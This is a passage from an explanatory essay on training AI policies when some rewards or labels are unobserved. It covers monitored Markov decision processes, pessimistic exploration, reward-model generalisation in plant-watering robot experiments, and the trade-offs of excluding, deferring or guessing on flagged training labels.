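If nothing better is available, a developer can have the policy act cautiously where its work can't be judged. Research on monitored Markov decision processes formalizes this idea. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the probabilities of each outcome depend only on the current state and action. The agent always sees the reward.

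In the monitored version, as Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe it, a second process called the monitor stands between the environment and the agent. The environment produces a reward rᴱ at every step. The monitor either shows that reward to the agent or shows a blank, written ⊥. The monitor has its own states and can give a reward rᴹ, for instance a cost for asking to be observed. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

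Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ)

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes environment rewards that the agent never sees. A supervisor who goes home stops giving feedback, but the job and the standard for doing it well stay the same. A flagged output is in much the same position, provided that some fact of the matter makes it good or bad.

Common learning methods can fail in this setting. In one example, an agent in a corridor is near a small coin at the left end, and a larger coin lies at the right end. The agent observes a coin's value only if it presses a button, which carries a penalty. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning they treat an untested option as excellent until observations show otherwise. An agent using such an algorithm never presses the button, so it stays equally optimistic about both coins and always takes the nearer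 one. Pressing the button brings no immediate benefit, but it is the only way to learn which coin is better. Paying an expert to judge flagged items is similar because it doesn't immediately improve the policy's outputs.

If the agent can never see some rewards, many possible worlds fit its experience equally well, and no amount of learning can tell it which one is real. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls such problems unsolvable and aims for the policy that is best in the worst of these worlds, where every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value.

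In their example, an agent chooses among three paths. The right path leads to a snake and the upward path to gold bars. The left path leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The pessimistic agent always takes the gold, even if the chest is there.

In one of the paper's test environments, the chest is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. By taking the gold, the cautious agent gives up 0.9 on every attempt if the chest is there, but comes out 10.1 ahead if the snake is. Going left is the better bet only if the agent has good reason to be more than 92% sure of the chest. With a worst outcome of −1, it would need to be only 55% sure, so whether caution makes sense depends a great deal on how bad the unseen outcome could be.

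An agent that assumed the worst from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent devote some episodes solely to observing rewards it hasn't yet seen and act pessimistically in the rest. They prove that the agent eventually behaves nearly as well as the best worst-case policy. The number of steps it may need grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If the hardest reward to see is visible one time in twenty, exploration can take about twenty times as long as if it were always visible.

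The algorithm beat an earlier one in 43 of 48 small test environments and matched it in the other five. Another test included places whose rewards the agent could never see. The researchers had set those rewards to −10, the worst possible value, so assuming the worst was always correct. The test shows that the agent can learn to be cautious, but it can't show how much reward the agent loses through caution when the hidden rewards are good.

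In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested simulated robots that water plants in a room. In the first experiment, a robot could ask to see its reward, at a penalty of 0.2. A robot that learned only from steps with a visible reward learned to ask every time it watered a plant, although it would have earned more by watering without asking. A robot that used a learned reward model to fill in missing rewards soon stopped asking and behaved almost perfectly.

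In the second experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. Its reward model generalized to the right half, and the robot watered the plants there about equally well. But when the researchers added cacti to the right half, with a one-point penalty for watering one, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, because it had never seen the penalty and generalized from the familiar plants.

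To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The policy learned to do well according to either the most pessimistic of ten randomly chosen models or the average of the five most pessimistic. The robot held back where the models disagreed. The ordinary robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, while the cautious robots watered it about 0.8 times and watered the familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did. If the unfamiliar plants had needed water, the cautious robots would have left them dry.

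This caution appears only where the reward models disagree, and five hundred models trained on the same data may share a mistake. The researchers did not try the cautious method in the room where the robot had never seen a penalty for watering cacti. These environments are also tiny compared with the range of tasks given to a language model.

For a language model, a cautious default would mean giving unjudgeable outputs the lowest plausible score. This is the penalty from the earlier examples, and it has the same side effect of reinforcing recognisably bad answers. It works better if the policy has an acceptable fallback, such as admitting that it can't complete the task or asking for help, just as the agent could fall back on the gold. The developer then gives up any good work the policy might have done on tasks that nobody can check.

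### The reply from defenders of exclusion

Defenders of exclusion can answer that each of these options lets some bad labels back into training. In the 1,000-task example, if experts judged all 275 flagged tasks and got 80% of them right, 55 wrong labels would enter the training data.

| Treatment of flagged tasks | Labels in training | Wrong labels | Labels on hard tasks | Wrong labels on hard tasks |
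|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 725 | 31 (4%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| Defer to experts | 1,000 | 86 (9%) | 300 | 72 (24%) |
| Guess | 1,000 | 169 (17%) | 300 | 144 (48%) |

Deferral more than doubles the overall error rate and triples the number of wrong labels on hard tasks. It also raises the number of right labels on hard tasks from 36 to 228, which is about three for each wrong label, compared with one and a half under exclusion. This is clearly an improvement if the experts' mistakes follow no pattern, but if the mistakes share a feature, the policy has 48 more wrong labels from which to learn it.

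The same objection applies to the other options to different degrees. An expert may rule out the right answer, and imitation training may copy the worse of two responses. A reward model's extrapolated scores and a model's own coherent labels can be wrong without anyone noticing. A cautious default goes further by assigning scores that the developer knows will be wrong for some items. In the earlier version of the example where evaluators flagged good answers more often than bad ones, 135 of the 240 flagged answers to hard tasks were good, and a cautious default would give all 135 the lowest score.

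Excluding flagged items leaves the 24 wrong labels that nobody flagged in the training data, and an expert who judges only flagged items won't find them either. Relabeling a whole category, as the VA-Judger team did, was therefore more thorough than waiting for flags.

The objection doesn't apply to a random audit used only to measure performance, because the policy is never trained on the audit's 30 judgements. It does apply if the developer then trains on those judgements with a weight of about nine each. Six wrong labels among the 30 would then count as 55, the same number as if experts with that error rate had judged all 275 items.
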